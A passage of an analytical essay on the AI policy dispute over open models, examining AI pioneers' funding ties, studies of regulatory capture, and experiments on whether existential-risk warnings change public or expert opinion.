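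Open release would weaken both Bengio's and LeCun's safeguards. If a developer published the weights of a predictor without goals, anyone could add a goal and a search procedure with fairly ordinary programming, so Bengio's safeguard would depend on who had the weights. LeCun's guardrails would be no safer, since a user could delete them.

### Employers, investors and donors

People on every side attribute their opponents' views to whoever pays them. A fair test of that explanation is whether the opponents held those views before they were paid and kept them after the payments stopped.

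LeCun does well on this test. Critics used to say that he defended open models because Meta published them, but LeCun says he helped persuade Meta to do so. He told the VivaTech audience that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to release Llama 2 openly, and that he and the company's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had argued vehemently for it until Zuckerberg agreed. This is his own account, and it flatters him. But he has since left Meta, Meta has become less open, and his opinion has not changed. His company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models, so he now has an interest in calling them a dead end, which also implies that they are not very dangerous.

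Hinton worked for Google for a decade, and limits on open models would help Google, which sells access to closed ones. But he left in 2023, and nine months later he was more definite about restricting open models than he had been at first. If he had held the view for Google's sake, he would have had less reason to press it after leaving. This test is weaker for Hinton than for LeCun, because Hinton said little in public about the danger while at Google, so there is no earlier position to compare.

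Andreessen Horowitz, which campaigned against SB 1047, invested in Li's start-up, World Labs. But in 2020, about four years before the company existed, Li was already asking the government to provide universities with computing power, and her worry about academic access in 2024 was much the same. She has still had reason to disclose her interests. She co-wrote a 2024 proposal for "evidence-based" AI policy, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argued that readers might have judged the proposal differently if they had known about some authors' conflicts of interest.

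Ng runs AI Fund, which creates and finances start-ups, and start-ups benefit from cheap open models. In 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. His interests therefore give him reasons both to attack Anthropic and to defend it, so no one could have predicted from them alone which he would do.

Safety groups rely on donors rather than customers. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism (EA), funded the Center for AI Safety. After seeing a list of SB-1047's supporters that included groups funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Garry Tan, who heads the start-up incubator Y Combinator, commented, "EA just doing EA things." Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety also focused on his opponents rather than the bill's provisions, saying that venture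 capitalists would probably oppose it "irrespective of its content".

Tan missed a better objection, which is that some of the safety movement's money comes from Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and so has a stake in closed models. Open-source advocates are entitled to point this out. But Tallinn had been paying for research on existential risk for about a decade by then, and he seems to have invested in Anthropic because of his fears.

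In most of these cases, people held their beliefs before they received funding. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues described this as a strategy in which companies support people whose sincere views already suit them, rather than trying to change anyone's mind. That would explain why nearly everyone in the dispute has a backer with matching interests, even if nobody has sold an opinion. Funding still matters because it determines which sincere people can afford an office near the legislature, but it doesn't show which of them is right.

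### The safety movement as a community

Some research supports critics who point to the safety movement rather than a particular donor. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024, based on observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation. They thought these had given a small group outsized influence on policy, and that the group might come to think too much alike.

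An ethnography of this kind can describe how a community forms its opinions, but it does not measure how much influence the community has. Close networks are also not unique to people who fear extinction. Members of r/LocalLLaMA have their own jargon, as do venture capitalists. The safety community is unusual mainly in how quickly officials began listening to it.

Some people have tried to bring the two camps together. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, argues that specialists in related kinds of safety work fail to share tools that could make open models safer because they use different terms and belong to different institutions.

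### What studies of capture have found

LeCun's charge assumes that large AI companies want strict rules. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared instead that companies would use their influence to get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and one of them thought that talk of regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run might cost a billion dollars. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of some accusations of regulatory capture, and list statements by Andreessen and LeCun among their examples.

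Seventeen interviews is a small sample, and the experts gave them before the fight over SB 1047. Larger studies support the same conclusion, however. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined 100 news articles and found 249 instances of methods that companies use to influence or evade regulation. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments used to justify this, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. They sorted the arguments into 11 groups, none of which consists of warnings about extinction, although much of the sample dates from around the Bletchley summit, when such warnings were widespread.

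The result depends heavily on judgement. Two people read each of the 100 articles, and before discussing them, they had identified exactly the same methods in only 21. Researchers who think of regulatory capture mainly as the weakening of rules are also more likely to notice arguments against regulation than appeals to fear in favour of it.

Legal scholars still raise the older worry about regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a new technology may open the way to capture by the dominant companies, because they know little about the subject and turn to those companies for help. Both accounts could be true of the same company at different times. It might oppose a law for as long as it can, then help write one that its rivals find harder to obey. *AI companies policy advocacy Sep 2025* (2025), a review of the companies'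 public record, concludes that they are probably even more hostile to regulation in private than in public. If so, scientists who ask for strict rules are mostly making trouble for the companies.

### Whether warnings change minds

A warning can lead to restrictions on open models only if it persuades somebody. The best evidence on whether such warnings persuade the public comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The experiments took place in 2024, with 10,800 American and British participants in all. Some participants read five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that the items differed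 more in content than in tone.

The catastrophic headlines slightly raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people's rating of how serious those harms would be dropped by 0.42 points out of ten, but this drop did not appear in the third. In every group, people considered bias, misinformation and job losses more likely than extinction.

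Some audiences changed their views more than others. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a talk at Harvard in which Soares himself argued that advanced AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates. None of the ten who called themselves experts did, and two lowered theirs. People who attend such a talk are hardly typical, and there was no control group. Field gave each of his experts one of four articles to read, and their views also barely changed.

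Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) have a practical interest in the question because they work for organisations that want the public to demand better AI policy. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

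None of these studies isolates the effect of a pioneer's name. Hoes and Gilardi compared kinds of news, not speakers. Field came closest, because one of the four articles he used was by Russell, and respondents liked it best. But the articles also differed in their arguments, so respondents may have preferred Russell's for its content rather than his name. A proper test would give everyone the same warning but attribute it to Hinton for some, an unknown professor for others, and the head of an AI company for the rest. If Hinton's name made no difference, LeCun would have less reason to worry about its influence.

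The participants in these studies also did not have to vote on a bill. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open how such warnings affect funding and the attention of regulators. A warning could leave most voters unmoved and still matter if it reached a few influential people. Warnings did reach some of them, as *Big bang, low bar* recalls that officials discussed existential risk in the White House and Downing Street before the Bletchley summit. But Britain's House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

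### Counting citations

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and inquiries about AI. Universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did in comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. These findings contrast with earlier researchers' warnings that companies might gain an advantage by flooding regulators with technical information.

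Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which agencies often cited comments they had rejected. About two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. The agencies seem to have cited these comments to show that they had read everything, which would protect them against lawsuits.

Another study that Tran and colleagues discuss compared the research cited by congressional committees and think tanks on the left and the right. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both sides. Politicians apparently look for scientists who support what they already want, much as supporters of SB 1047 quoted Hinton and its opponents quoted Li.

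A citation is therefore poor evidence that a scientist caused a law. The effect of the 2023 warnings is also hard to separate from other causes. ChatGPT had appeared only months earlier, and legislators had been using it themselves. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT's success explains both the rush of investment in AI and the growing fear of it.
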